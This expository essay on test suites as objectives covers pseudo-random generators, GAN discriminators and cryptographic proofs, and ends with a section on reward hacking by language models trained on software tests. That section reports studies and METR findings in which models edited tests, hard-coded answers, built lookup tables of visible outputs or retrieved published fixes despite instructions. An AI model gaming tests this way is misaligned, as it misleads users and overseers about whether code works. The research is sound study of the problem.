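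No program can compute this deficiency for every string. If one could, a short program could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A computer can only approach the deficiency from below, by running more and more short programs and noting which ones print the string. It may eventually find a pattern, but it can never confirm that there is none.

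A file compressor is a practical version of this test. A random file has about a 10⁻²⁹ chance of shrinking by 12 bytes, so a reduction of that size is strong evidence that a file isn't random. A file that doesn't shrink may still have a pattern that the compressor doesn't detect, as the digits of π do.

The universal test would also be useless for choosing a generator, because every generator's long outputs are compressible and fail it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that cryptography avoids this problem by assuming the observer has limited computing power.

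### Wang's two constructions

The NIST suite mainly tests individual strings, while the cryptographic definition concerns the source that produces them. In *On the Design of LIL Tests for (Pseudo) Random Generators*, Wang (2014) used this difference to construct two sources that he says pass NIST's analysis but are easy to distinguish from random ones.

The first source produces good strings 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the first half of the string is all zeros. At a significance level of 0.01, a truly random source also fails each test 1% of the time, so both pass about 990 times in 1,000. Sorting the p-values into ten bins may not reveal the difference either, because the bad strings fall into the lowest bin, as ordinary failures do. But a distinguisher that checks whether the first half is all zeros has an advantage of about 0.01. This advantage does not shrink as the strings get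 longer, so it is not negligible.

Wang chooses the good strings from those that no program can shorten by more than two bits, and says that such strings are guaranteed to pass the NIST tests. This can't be true of the whole suite. At least three quarters of all strings are incompressible in this sense, but roughly 80% of truly random strings get at least one failing result out of 161, so many incompressible strings must fail. The construction still works if the good strings are chosen from those that pass. Wang notes that the function need not be computable, so this is a theoretical example, not a program someone could run.

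His second construction is more practical. It takes any generator that passes the NIST analysis and flips every bit of an output unless the output has more zeros than ones. The new generator never produces more ones than zeros. A truly random source does so about half the time, so counting ones and zeros distinguishes the two with an advantage of about 0.5.

Wang writes that "it is easy to show" that the new generator still passes, including the check on the distribution of p-values, but he gives no proof. The formulas in the NIST manual show how flipping every bit affects each test:

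| Effect on the p-values | Tests |
|---|---|
| None | frequency, frequency within blocks, runs, Fourier transform, Maurer's universal, serial, approximate entropy, cumulative sums |
| Sub-tests exchange results | non-overlapping templates, random excursions, random excursions variant |
| May change | longest run of ones, overlapping template, matrix rank, linear complexity |

Wang's claim follows directly for the eight tests in the first row, because every string keeps its p-value. The claim is plausible for the other seven tests but needs an argument. In sequences of a million bits, the flipping lowers the average share of ones only from 50% to about 49.96%, which leaves these tests little to detect.

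The frequency test misses the flaw because it ignores the sign of the imbalance. The same test would reject the sequences if they were joined, because the surplus of zeros across 1,000 sequences of a million bits each adds up to about 25 standard deviations.

Wang's remedy is to compare the distribution of a statistic over many sequences with the distribution that theory predicts. He applied this to the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the balance of ones and zeros drifts as a sequence grows. The NIST suite does not test this law. On a scale from 0 to 1, several common generators were about 0.07 from the predicted distribution with 1,000 sequences, and one that uses the SHA-256 hash function was 0.02 away with 10,000. Wang considers these distances too large for cryptography. But a distance caused only by sampling noise would also fall from 0.07 to about 0.022 with ten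 times as much data, so the measured distances may be mostly noise.

He also restates a theorem from his earlier work: a source that produces only incompressible strings is not pseudo-random. A string that starts with enough zeros is compressible, because a program can replace those zeros with a brief instruction. If K zeros are enough, a truly random source produces a string starting with K zeros once in 2^K strings, and the incompressible source never does. The difference may be tiny, but it stays the same as the strings get longer, so it is not negligible. Wang concludes that a good generator must fail each test with a certain probability. A reward that penalises every failure pushes the generator to fail less often than it should.

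### When the test is a neural network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns its test instead of using a fixed one. One network, the generator, turns random input into an output such as a picture of a face. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. The two train against each other until the discriminator does no better than chance. Unlike a fixed battery of tests, the discriminator keeps learning to detect new flaws during training.

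But *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that the discriminator's size limits what the generator's success can prove. If a discriminator has p parameters, a source that picks from a fixed list of about p/ε² pictures, ignoring logarithmic factors, can keep the discriminator's advantage down to ε. The reasoning resembles that for the list of 164,000 strings. There are few enough substantially different discriminators of this size that one list can represent the true distribution well enough for all of them. More real photographs don't help, because the limit is the discriminator's capacity. The training objective therefore can't ensure that the generator's pictures are varied, and the paper reports that a follow-up study confirmed this in experiments.

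In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) explained that the set of discriminators must be large enough to identify the true distribution, but small enough for results on the training data to carry over to new data. They proved that even networks with a single neuron can be enough to identify the distribution. If no such network has any advantage, whatever its weights, the two distributions are identical. This is compatible with the earlier result because that result allows an advantage of up to ε. Halving ε makes the list about four times as long, and no finite list can bring the advantage to zero for every distribution. In practice, training shows only that the advantage is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this can mean either that the generator is close to its target or that the discriminators are too weak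 to detect the difference.

Larger discriminators don't remove the problem entirely. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers all discriminators of polynomial size whose output doesn't change too sharply with their input. It relies on a standard cryptographic assumption that a pseudorandom generator can be secure even if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. Under this assumption, there are simple generator networks whose output is far from the target distribution, but none of these discriminators can tell the two apart. Distance here means how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

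Chen and colleagues tried this with a generator that stretches 50 bits to 200, computing each output bit from five seed bits. It can produce at most one in 2^150 of the possible 200-bit strings. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers, and none learned to tell the output from random strings. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove no network could. A search through all 2^50 seeds, about 10¹⁵, would tell the two apart.

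A generator with a short list of pictures will eventually repeat itself, and a user may notice. But if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a generator's output from the true distribution, no efficient application can either. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that matching the true distribution may be too strict a goal. They also doubt that ordinary training would produce a generator like theirs.

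In *Defensive Generation* (2026), the learner's explicit goal is to find a model that passes a set of tests chosen in advance, meaning that none of them can refute it with the observed data. Earlier methods either handled only simple yes-or-no outcomes or had to check the tests one by one, which ruled out very large sets. The guarantee that the model passes still covers only the chosen tests.

Proving that a generator passes every test in a large class is difficult without an assumption. Chen and colleagues showed that such a proof, even for fairly small discriminators of fixed depth, would imply major new results about the limits of circuits, including one that would settle whether the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ in power, an open question at the time.

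### Guarantees from the design

Cryptographers therefore start by assuming that a particular problem is hard. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, since recovering the primes from their product appears to be hard. Goldreich's primer includes the central theorem that generators that pass every efficient test exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

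The construction is simplest when the one-way function f rearranges the strings of each length, so that no two inputs give the same output. It also needs a hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but which no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Starting from a seed s, the generator applies f repeatedly and outputs one bit each time:

b(s), b(f(s)), b(f(f(s))), …

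This works because no efficient method can predict b(x) from the bits that come after it. Those bits can all be computed from f(x), so a successful predictor would also be a way to guess b(x) from f(x), which contradicts the assumption. By Yao's theorem, the output therefore passes every efficient test when read backwards. The original output does too, because reversing a string is easy.

This proof turns any successful test into an attack on the hard problem. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls the general method a reconstruction procedure. The designer doesn't need to know which tests people will invent, because any test that exposed the generator would also disprove the assumption about f. A generator trained on the NIST suite has no comparable proof behind it, whatever its score.

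The guarantee depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP. The guarantee also requires a random seed that the attacker doesn't know, a condition that wasn't met when Saarinen ran standard ciphers with public seeds. Finally, it describes what happens as seeds get longer, and is less informative about any particular length. For one-way functions in general, the construction Goldreich describes loses so much strength that matching a function with 128-bit inputs could take a seed of about 128⁸ bits, or 9 petabytes. Later constructions need much shorter seeds.

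Designers often build generators from a cipher such as AES. They can prove that the generator is secure if the cipher is, but nobody has derived the security of AES from the difficulty of a simpler problem. Confidence in AES comes from decades of failed attempts to break it.

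## Keeping the tests out of the objective

Generators whose security rests on a hard problem are slow, so most simulations use faster ones without a security proof. As a weaker safeguard, designers of these faster generators choose them by other means, such as mathematical analysis, and save the randomness tests for afterward, so that a pass still counts as evidence.

### Theory first

The first designers had little theory to guide them. In 1951, John von Neumann held that methods for making random digits "should merely be judged by their results" (quoted in Steele and Vigna's *LXM*, 2021). Also in 1951, Forsythe tried three versions of von Neumann's middle-square method, which squares a number and keeps the middle digits. Two failed quickly. The third passed three of four tests on 100,000 digits but failed the fourth, which counts pairs of digits, so Forsythe advised against using it.

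Later designers learned to calculate some of a generator's properties from its formula. The spectral test, published in 1967, uses a linear congruential generator's constants rather than its output to find the distance between the parallel planes on which its points lie. For RANDU's triples, that distance is 1/√(9² + 6² + 1²), or about 0.09. Well-chosen constants of the same size could reduce it to about 0.001. The calculation involves no sample, so the result doesn't depend on chance. Pierre L'Ecuyer, one of the creators of TestU01, published tables of multipliers that do well on this measure, and Steele and Vigna use some of these multipliers.

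Their LXM generators run two simple generators side by side. L is a linear congruential generator with state s. X has state x and computes its next state by shifting and XORing the bits of the current one. A mixing function, M, then scrambles the sum of the two outputs by multiplying and shifting:

output = mix(s + x)

In one version, L has a period of 2⁶⁴ and X a period of 2¹²⁸ − 1. These numbers have no common factor, so the pair returns to its starting point only after 2⁶⁴ × (2¹²⁸ − 1) steps.

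The output is also even, as a smaller version shows. Let L cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and let X cycle through 1, 2 and 3. The pair repeats every 12 steps, and in that time each value of L is paired with each value of X exactly once. For any one value of X, the sums modulo 4 therefore include 0, 1, 2 and 3 once each, so every sum appears three times per 12-step cycle. The same argument works at full size. The mixing function preserves the balance because it never maps two inputs to the same output.

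Evenness over a full period is not enough, since a counter has it too. The low bits are a particular concern because the lowest bit of L alternates, the next repeats every four steps, and the period doubles with each higher bit. Steele and Vigna found that PractRand could detect flaws in the low bits of the sum, so they added the mixing function.

They also had a structural reason. Changing the constant that L adds at each step only shifts or flips its sequence, so parallel streams that differ only in this constant would resemble each other. A nonlinear mixing function should hide the resemblance, but they have no proof that it does. They write that "beyond this point theory offers us little firm guidance" and turn to testing.

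They made over 50,000 complete runs of BigCrush and over 52,000 of PractRand. BigCrush tests only one stream, so they combined up to 17 million streams into one by taking a number from each in turn. Their main comparison covered three mixing functions and five ways of starting the streams. None of the 2,520 BigCrush runs with a mixing function failed. Without a mixing function, the result depended on how the streams started. When each stream's X component started just one step after the previous stream's, 162 of 168 runs failed.

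### What evolved generators were selected for

Other researchers have used artificial evolution to search for generators. The program scores a population of candidate formulas, keeps the better ones, recombines and alters them, and repeats. The score, called fitness, has the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the designers have to decide whether to base it on randomness tests.

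Hernandez, Seznec and Isasi argued in 2004 that randomness tests should be kept out of the objective. They said that generators evolved on a set of tests score almost perfectly on those tests but usually "quickly fail other, not related, previously unseen, tests", including very simple ones. They gave no figures for this and conceded that evolving generators on tests sometimes works.

They measured the avalanche effect instead, which means that flipping one bit of a function's input should change about half the output bits. Their program fed each candidate 1,024 random 32-bit numbers, flipped one bit of each, and counted how many of the 32 output bits changed. Ideally, these counts follow the same distribution as the number of heads in 32 coin tosses. The closer a candidate's counts came to that distribution, the higher its fitness.

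The average alone would have been a poor target. A function could set 16 output bits to 1 when its input has an odd number of ones, and output only zeros otherwise. Flipping any input bit would then change exactly 16 output bits, giving a perfect average even though the function has only two possible outputs. The full distribution shows the flaw because the number of changed bits never varies.

After ten runs, they combined the three fittest formulas into one generator and only then tested it for randomness. For ten different sets of seeds, it passed a battery by Marsaglia and Tsang that was newer and harder than Diehard. These tests were fully held out, since no result from them had influenced the generator.

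Avalanche is still a proxy, because it describes one application of a function, while a generator may apply the function to its own output repeatedly. Even a truly random function on 32-bit numbers would typically return to an earlier value after about 80,000 steps, and the fitness score does not measure how soon a function repeats. Hernandez and colleagues also warn that their generator can produce very poor output if the seeds are all zero, and they don't recommend it for cryptography.

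Entropy is a more common choice of fitness. Tomassini, Sipper and colleagues (1999) used it in *Generating high-quality random numbers in parallel by cellular automata* to evolve cellular automata. These were rows of cells that each held a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell used a rule to compute its new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A cell's fitness was the entropy of short patterns in the bits it produced. In more than 100 experiments, four rules came to dominate. One takes the XOR of the two neighbours, another takes the XOR of all three cells, and the other two invert these results.

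A 50-cell automaton that the team had evolved earlier got 13 passes out of 18 on the Diehard battery. The p-values showed a repeating pattern, so the team tried keeping only one bit in six, then settled on one in three as a compromise between quality and speed. With that change, the automaton passed all 18.

The second score is weaker evidence than the first, because the team chose the change after seeing the Diehard results. Discarding bits also leaves the generator predictable. Like the Mersenne Twister, all four rules are built from XOR, so the linear complexity of each cell's output is at most 51 in a 50-cell automaton. Anyone who has seen about 100 of the bits kept from one cell can compute all the later ones.

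In another check, Tomassini and colleagues found a separate problem. The same automaton produced correlated sequences when started from different states. A version they had assembled by hand, assigning the four rules to cells at random, showed no such correlation.

The group later moved to two-dimensional grids. In *On the Generation of High-Quality Random Numbers by Two-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, Tomassini, Sipper and Perrenoud (2000) call high entropy a necessary "but by no means sufficient" condition, so they ran the Diehard tests after evolution had finished. Their best evolved grids passed every test.

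Kösemen, Dalkılıç and Aydın (2018) used genetic programming to design a generator for tiny radio tags that run without a battery (*Genetic programming-based pseudorandom number generator for wireless identification and sensing platform*). Their fitness score was the total entropy of patterns of 1 to 8 bits and of 16 bits, over two seeds, with a maximum of 18. They chose a formula that scored 17.994, although the search found others above 17.999, because the formulas with the highest entropy did not reliably do well on the NIST suite.

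The chosen formula passed all the NIST tests, but the NIST results had influenced the choice, so the suite was no longer held out. The team also ran the suite on only 32 sequences, fewer than the 55 that the NIST manual requires for checking whether p-values are uniform.

| Generator | What the search rewarded | Later test results | Did these results change the generator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | avalanche effect | passed all | no |
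| Tomassini and colleagues, 50 cells | entropy of short patterns | 13 of 18 on Diehard, then 18 | yes, it now discards two bits in three |
| Kösemen and colleagues | entropy of patterns up to 16 bits | passed all NIST tests | yes, they ruled out formulas with higher entropy |

The fitness function can also include one of the evaluation tests from the start. Picek and Jakobovic (2020), in *Evolutionary computation and machine learning in cryptology*, suggest using the NIST suite's approximate entropy test as the fitness function when the aim is a small, fast generator that passes the whole suite. According to Kösemen and colleagues, a group that included Picek and Jakobovic had combined this test with the avalanche criterion in 2016. Approximate entropy is then no longer a held-out test, and the serial test hardly is either, because it counts the same kind of overlapping patterns.

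### Learning from an existing generator

The network in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* learned to imitate the Mersenne Twister by predicting the next number in its output, reduced to 16 bits. The training objective contained no randomness test, so the NIST suite was a fair check.

The network's output failed four of the 15 tests: both tests based on random walks, Maurer's universal test and the approximate entropy test. The paper attributes the universal test failure to the network repeating patterns from its training data, which makes the output compressible. This is plausible because the training set held only 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits, and a network with 12 layers could memorise much of that. The near-perfect accuracy reported in the paper was measured on the training data, so it can't show whether the network learned the algorithm or memorised the examples.

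Imitation also limits what such a generator can achieve. A perfect copy of the Mersenne Twister would have the same linear structure and fail the same linear complexity tests.

### When the measure is close to the goal

Designers don't always need to keep the measure out of the objective. The language-model search for quasi-Monte Carlo points optimised star discrepancy directly, and a theorem supports this choice. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality concerns estimates of an integral that average a function f over a set of points:

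error ≤ V(f) · D*

Here V(f) measures how much the function varies, and D* is the star discrepancy. Lowering D* lowers the maximum error for every function with finite variation, including those the designers never considered. No comparable theorem links a high average NIST score to better simulations.

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Program Synthesis for Quasi-Monte Carlo Design* reports a discrepancy of 0.0150 for 100 points in two dimensions, compared with 0.0188 for the best earlier set. The gains began at 40 points. With 30 points, the best published set had the lower discrepancy, 0.0424 compared with 0.0438 for the new set.

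In two dimensions, the program calculated the discrepancy exactly. In three, it searched for the worst box among randomly chosen ones, so it could miss the worst and report too low a value. Minimising this estimate may favour point sets whose worst box is hard to find. There is no sign of this for sets of up to eight points, where the reported values never fall below the proven optimum. Larger sets have no proven optimum to compare with.

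The same study included a narrower search, aimed only at reducing the error in pricing one Asian option, a financial contract whose payoff depends on an asset's average price. The search used Sobol' sequences, a standard source of evenly spread points, and tuned their direction numbers, the integers that their quality depends on. Each price estimate used 8,192 points.

At that size, the mean squared error on the training option fell by about 9%. The researcher then tried the new numbers on other contracts and sample sizes. With 512 points or more, they generally reduced the error for other Asian options and several other types of contract, but not for barrier options, whose payoff jumps if the price crosses a set level. With 256 points or fewer, the error rose in all six Asian option scenarios. The search had improved the sequence for smooth payoffs and large samples, the conditions the researcher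 had used to measure success.

### What each check can find

The simplest check on a finished generator is to repeat the tests with several seeds, which shows whether a result depended on one particular seed. This will usually miss rare bad seeds. If one seed in 10,000 is bad, even the 896 seeds that Antunes used for each generator have only about a 9% chance of including one.

SplitMix, a generator in the standard Java library, had this kind of flaw. It adds a fixed number to its state at each step and then mixes the result. Its designers tested it with TestU01 and Dieharder, and built in a way to avoid fixed numbers with almost all bits equal, which they knew would work badly. But Steele and Vigna describe other bad choices the designers had not anticipated. For example, if three times the fixed number is almost all zeros in binary, states three steps apart are too similar for the mixing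 function to separate.

Reviewers can look for such cases by choosing awkward seeds. Steele and Vigna gave parallel LXM streams additive constants that differed only by multiples of 32. All 2,000 BigCrush runs passed when the generators used a mixing function, but 10 to 48 of every 125 runs failed without one, depending on the version. They also built a case the mixing function could not handle, in which two streams had identical starting states and their constants differed only in the highest bit.

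Another check is to rearrange the bits. BigCrush works on numbers between 0 and 1, and the usual conversion from a 64-bit output keeps only the top 53 bits, so a flaw confined to the lowest 11 has no effect on the result. Steele and Vigna therefore ran BigCrush three times on each generator, once as usual, once with the bits reversed, and once with each output split into two halves. They saw no obvious differences between the three. Rearranging the bits helps only when a flaw is in particular positions.

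Longer streams can expose very small biases. According to Steele and Vigna, designers now routinely run PractRand on at least 4 terabytes of output. In that much data, a simple count of ones would reveal a bias of about one part in two million. They find that the length at which a generator fails is more informative than a p-value from a fixed length, because it varies less between runs and separates weak generators from slightly weak ones. But more data doesn't help if no test checks for the right pattern, so the digits of π would presumably pass at any length.

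A full-size generator can pass every test and still be close to failing. To find out how much margin a design has, designers also test versions with a smaller state. If a much smaller version still passes, the full-size one is probably not close to failing. Melissa O'Neill, the designer of PCG, has promoted this approach, and Steele and Vigna used it to test three small versions of LXM.

Small versions can fail just because they are small. A generator that outputs its whole 32-bit state can't produce the same number twice within its period, while a truly random source would produce about 116 matching pairs in a million 32-bit numbers. Such a failure is weak evidence about the full-size design. Testing small versions can also miss errors in constants that only the full-size version uses.

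A battery that the designers did not use can detect flaws that their own battery misses. In Steele and Vigna's main comparison, LXM generators without a mixing function passed BigCrush when the streams took their starting states from other LXM generators' output, although PractRand could detect flaws in the low bits. But a new battery adds little if it measures the same things as the old one. Kösemen and colleagues followed the NIST suite with the program ENT, but their search had already maximised ENT's first measure, the entropy of the output's bytes.

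A computer can also search for new tests. *Towards Cryptographic Function Distinguishers* (2013) describes small software circuits that evolve to tell a cipher's output from random data. A circuit's fitness is the share of strings it labels correctly. The researchers weakened the ciphers by running fewer rounds of their scrambling step, for the same reason that others shrink a generator's state. With some exceptions, the circuits detected the ciphers' output up to about the same number of rounds as the NIST suite and Dieharder did. Picek and Jakobovic consider neural networks more promising because these networks match or surpass the best conventional methods in some attacks on ciphers.

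These learned distinguishers need held-out data of their own. If a search tries 10,000 useless circuits on the same 1,000 strings, the best one will label about 56% correctly by luck, and only fresh strings will show that it does no better than chance. A failed search is weak evidence that the generator is good. For example, the four discriminators that Chen and colleagues trained found nothing, although a search through all the seeds would have exposed their generator.

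The last check is for an expert to study the design and try to break it. Saarinen complains that people often use statistical testing as a substitute for this work. The radio tag generator shows what can go wrong. The standard for these tags requires that nobody can predict a 16-bit number with a probability above 0.025%. Kösemen and colleagues considered this requirement met because the correlation between successive bytes was below 0.00025. But a look at the design shows that each 64-bit output is also the input for the next step. Anyone who knows the published formula and sees one complete output, which is four 16-bit numbers, can therefore predict everything that follows with certainty.

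Expert review has limits too. Reviewers try only the attacks they know or can think of, and a review of the formula won't reveal mistakes in the program that runs it, such as a predictable seed.

### How a held-out test loses its value

Suppose every sound design passes a battery of tests and nine out of ten flawed designs fail it. One designer starts from mathematical analysis, and 90 of her 100 designs are sound. All 90 pass, along with one of the ten flawed designs, so about 99% of her passing designs are sound. Another designer tries formulas more or less at random, and only 10 of his 100 designs are sound. Those 10 pass along with nine of the 90 flawed ones, so only about 53% of his passing designs are sound. The same test result is therefore much stronger evidence for her design than for his.

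Running the battery again on his 19 remaining designs would not help, because the nine flawed ones have only flaws that it can't detect. A new battery that tests for different flaws might catch eight of them. But if he then adjusts those eight until they pass as well, he may repair some of them and, in others, only change the flaw into one that neither battery detects. He couldn't tell from the results which ones he had repaired.

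The kind of revision therefore matters. When Tomassini and colleagues discarded two bits in three, they removed the patterns that Diehard had detected but kept the XOR rules that had produced them. Steele and Vigna also revised their design after a test exposed a flaw, but they changed its structure by adding a nonlinear step to an otherwise mostly linear generator. Even so, the generator's later passes on PractRand are weaker evidence about its low bits than a pass at the first attempt would have been.

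A battery can also lose value for the whole field. Steele and Vigna describe the history of generators since the 1950s as a competition between generators and tests. Anyone can download BigCrush and PractRand, and a designer whose generator fails will normally fix or abandon it before publishing. Most new generators therefore pass both, whether or not their designers deliberately tuned them. A battery written after a generator was published can't have influenced the generator's design. The Mersenne Twister appeared nine years before the paper that presented BigCrush, and it fails both of BigCrush's linear complexity tests.

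## Reward hacking in AI systems trained on software tests

Developers train language models on programming tasks and reward them when their code passes a suite of tests. This is like a designer revising a number generator until it passes a battery of randomness tests, except that the training is automatic and covers thousands of tasks. A test suite checks only some of the cases in which users want the program to work.

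### How a test suite becomes a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, explains how to build such rewards from real software projects. When developers fix a bug, they often add tests for the fix in the same proposed change. An automated pipeline separates the fix from the tests and restores the faulty code. The model receives this code and a description of the problem, and its reward depends on whether its version passes the tests. A test suite qualifies only if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix. The tests can therefore distinguish those two programs, but they may still accept other wrong programs.

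The reward is usually all or nothing. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents keep building on their own earlier code, uses

r = 1 if the code passes every check, and 0 otherwise

When the task is to make a program faster, the reward is the product of two such scores, r = c · v, where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the speed-up exceeds a threshold. A fast program with wrong outputs therefore gets no reward.

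In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt gets a weight, known as its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail honestly and the eighth passes by a trick. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the trick has an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. If four of the eight had passed, each passing attempt would have an advantage of only 1. Training therefore reinforces a successful hack most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet solve honestly.

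Such a reward can be based on only a few tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for example, trained models with GRPO on hard competition problems, using at most ten test cases per problem.

### What counts as a hack

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the visible tests check only that 7 is prime and 8 is not. One program stores these two answers and returns "not prime" for every other number. Another returns "prime" for every odd number and "not prime" for every even number. Both earn the full reward. A held-out test on 11 exposes only the first program, and one on 9 exposes only the second.

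In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) count stored answers as reward hacking, along with changes to the test files that make the tests easier to pass. They call shortcuts like the odd-number rule heuristic solutions and put them in a grey area, because a programmer who can't solve a problem might submit one as a best effort. *The Verification Horizon* also counts it as reward hacking when a model retrieves the published fix instead of working it out. Code obtained this way may be entirely correct, in which case even held-out tests of the code can't reveal the hack.

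*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that an honest program can fail a held-out test because it contains a mistake, so failure alone does not prove hacking. The study counts a solution as a hack only if a monitor finds copied test values or hard-coded answers in its code.

Test suites can also reject correct programs. The Qwen team found tests that required a spelling mistake from the original project, and others that checked for something not in the task description. On such a task, a hack can get the full reward even if an honest solution gets none.

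### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created this situation deliberately. They changed one expected answer in a test suite, or added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that no program could both follow the written task and pass. They told the models to put the written task first and to leave the tests alone, so an agent's pass rate is its cheating rate. The benchmark contains 103 programming puzzles and 349 bug fixes from real projects, with a separate version for each kind of change.

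OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one altered answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, counted how often the tests had called it, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal. The models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating on a hard task may require a good understanding of the code.

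The cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't show how often a model cheats when an honest solution can pass. Some passes may also result from misunderstandings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following an incorrect test as a way to stay compatible with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a mistake.

Gabor and colleagues found a similar pattern without altering any tests. Nine of their 154 problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests rejected some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on four of those nine problems, but on only one of the other 145.

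### The gap between visible and held-out tests

To measure what visible tests miss, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 larger tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately. The held-out tests combined the same features, without requiring anything that the specification did not. The study measures reward hacking by the gap

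Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gaps tended to be larger for bigger programs. Their 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs, and wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table because it compared candidates only by their scores on the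 visible tests.

Cases like this were rare. Most gaps came from features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because it handled each type of query with separate code that couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because combining features is harder than implementing each one, and an honest programmer with limited skill would also leave a gap. Whatever its cause, the gap shows how far the visible score overstates a program's quality.

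*BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, also found that a small drop in score on held-out data is weak evidence of a hack. Most runs did at least slightly worse on that data, whether or not they contained a hack. The median drop was much larger in runs that a language model judged to be hacks, but the model had already seen the held-out scores.

EvilGenie shows how well held-out tests work as a detector. Gabor and colleagues withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and checked the results with language models and human reviewers. Their percentages for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4 on the 145 unambiguous problems, correspond to these counts:

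| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

A detector that flags every case in the middle column would raise six alarms, two of them false. It would miss three heuristics that passed every test and two hacks that failed even the visible tests. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they probably shared many of that collection's gaps.

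Language models did better as judges. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 caught every known hack and raised one false alarm. But only 12 of the 308 solutions in the judges' test set were known hacks. The human reviewers also focused on solutions that an automatic method had flagged, so they could have overlooked a hack that every method missed.

### Rates in newer models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that leading models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them, so reward hacking is not always the result of a misunderstanding.

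*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from METR's tests in which instructions did little to reduce hacking. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. When the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per prompt. If so, the differences could be due to chance.

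Rogero also collects results from 2026. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real coding problems. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

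Some newer models hack less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. With a prompt against hacking, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1's rate of successful cheating during training was at or near the lowest among the company's recent models.

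The studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. The results may differ because a stronger model can raise its score on an impossible task only by cheating, while on a SpecBench task it can also write a better program.

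### What happens as training continues

Most of these rates come from finished models. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how a proxy reward and the true reward diverge during optimisation, using reward models instead of software tests. A reward model is trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its predictions then serve as the reward. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model, so that the true reward was known, and trained smaller proxy models on its choices.

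*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result. The gold reward at first rose in proportion to √K, then levelled off or fell as optimisation continued. Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, which measures how much optimisation changed the probabilities of the policy's answers.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how this depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the average gain over the original policy is at most

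σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

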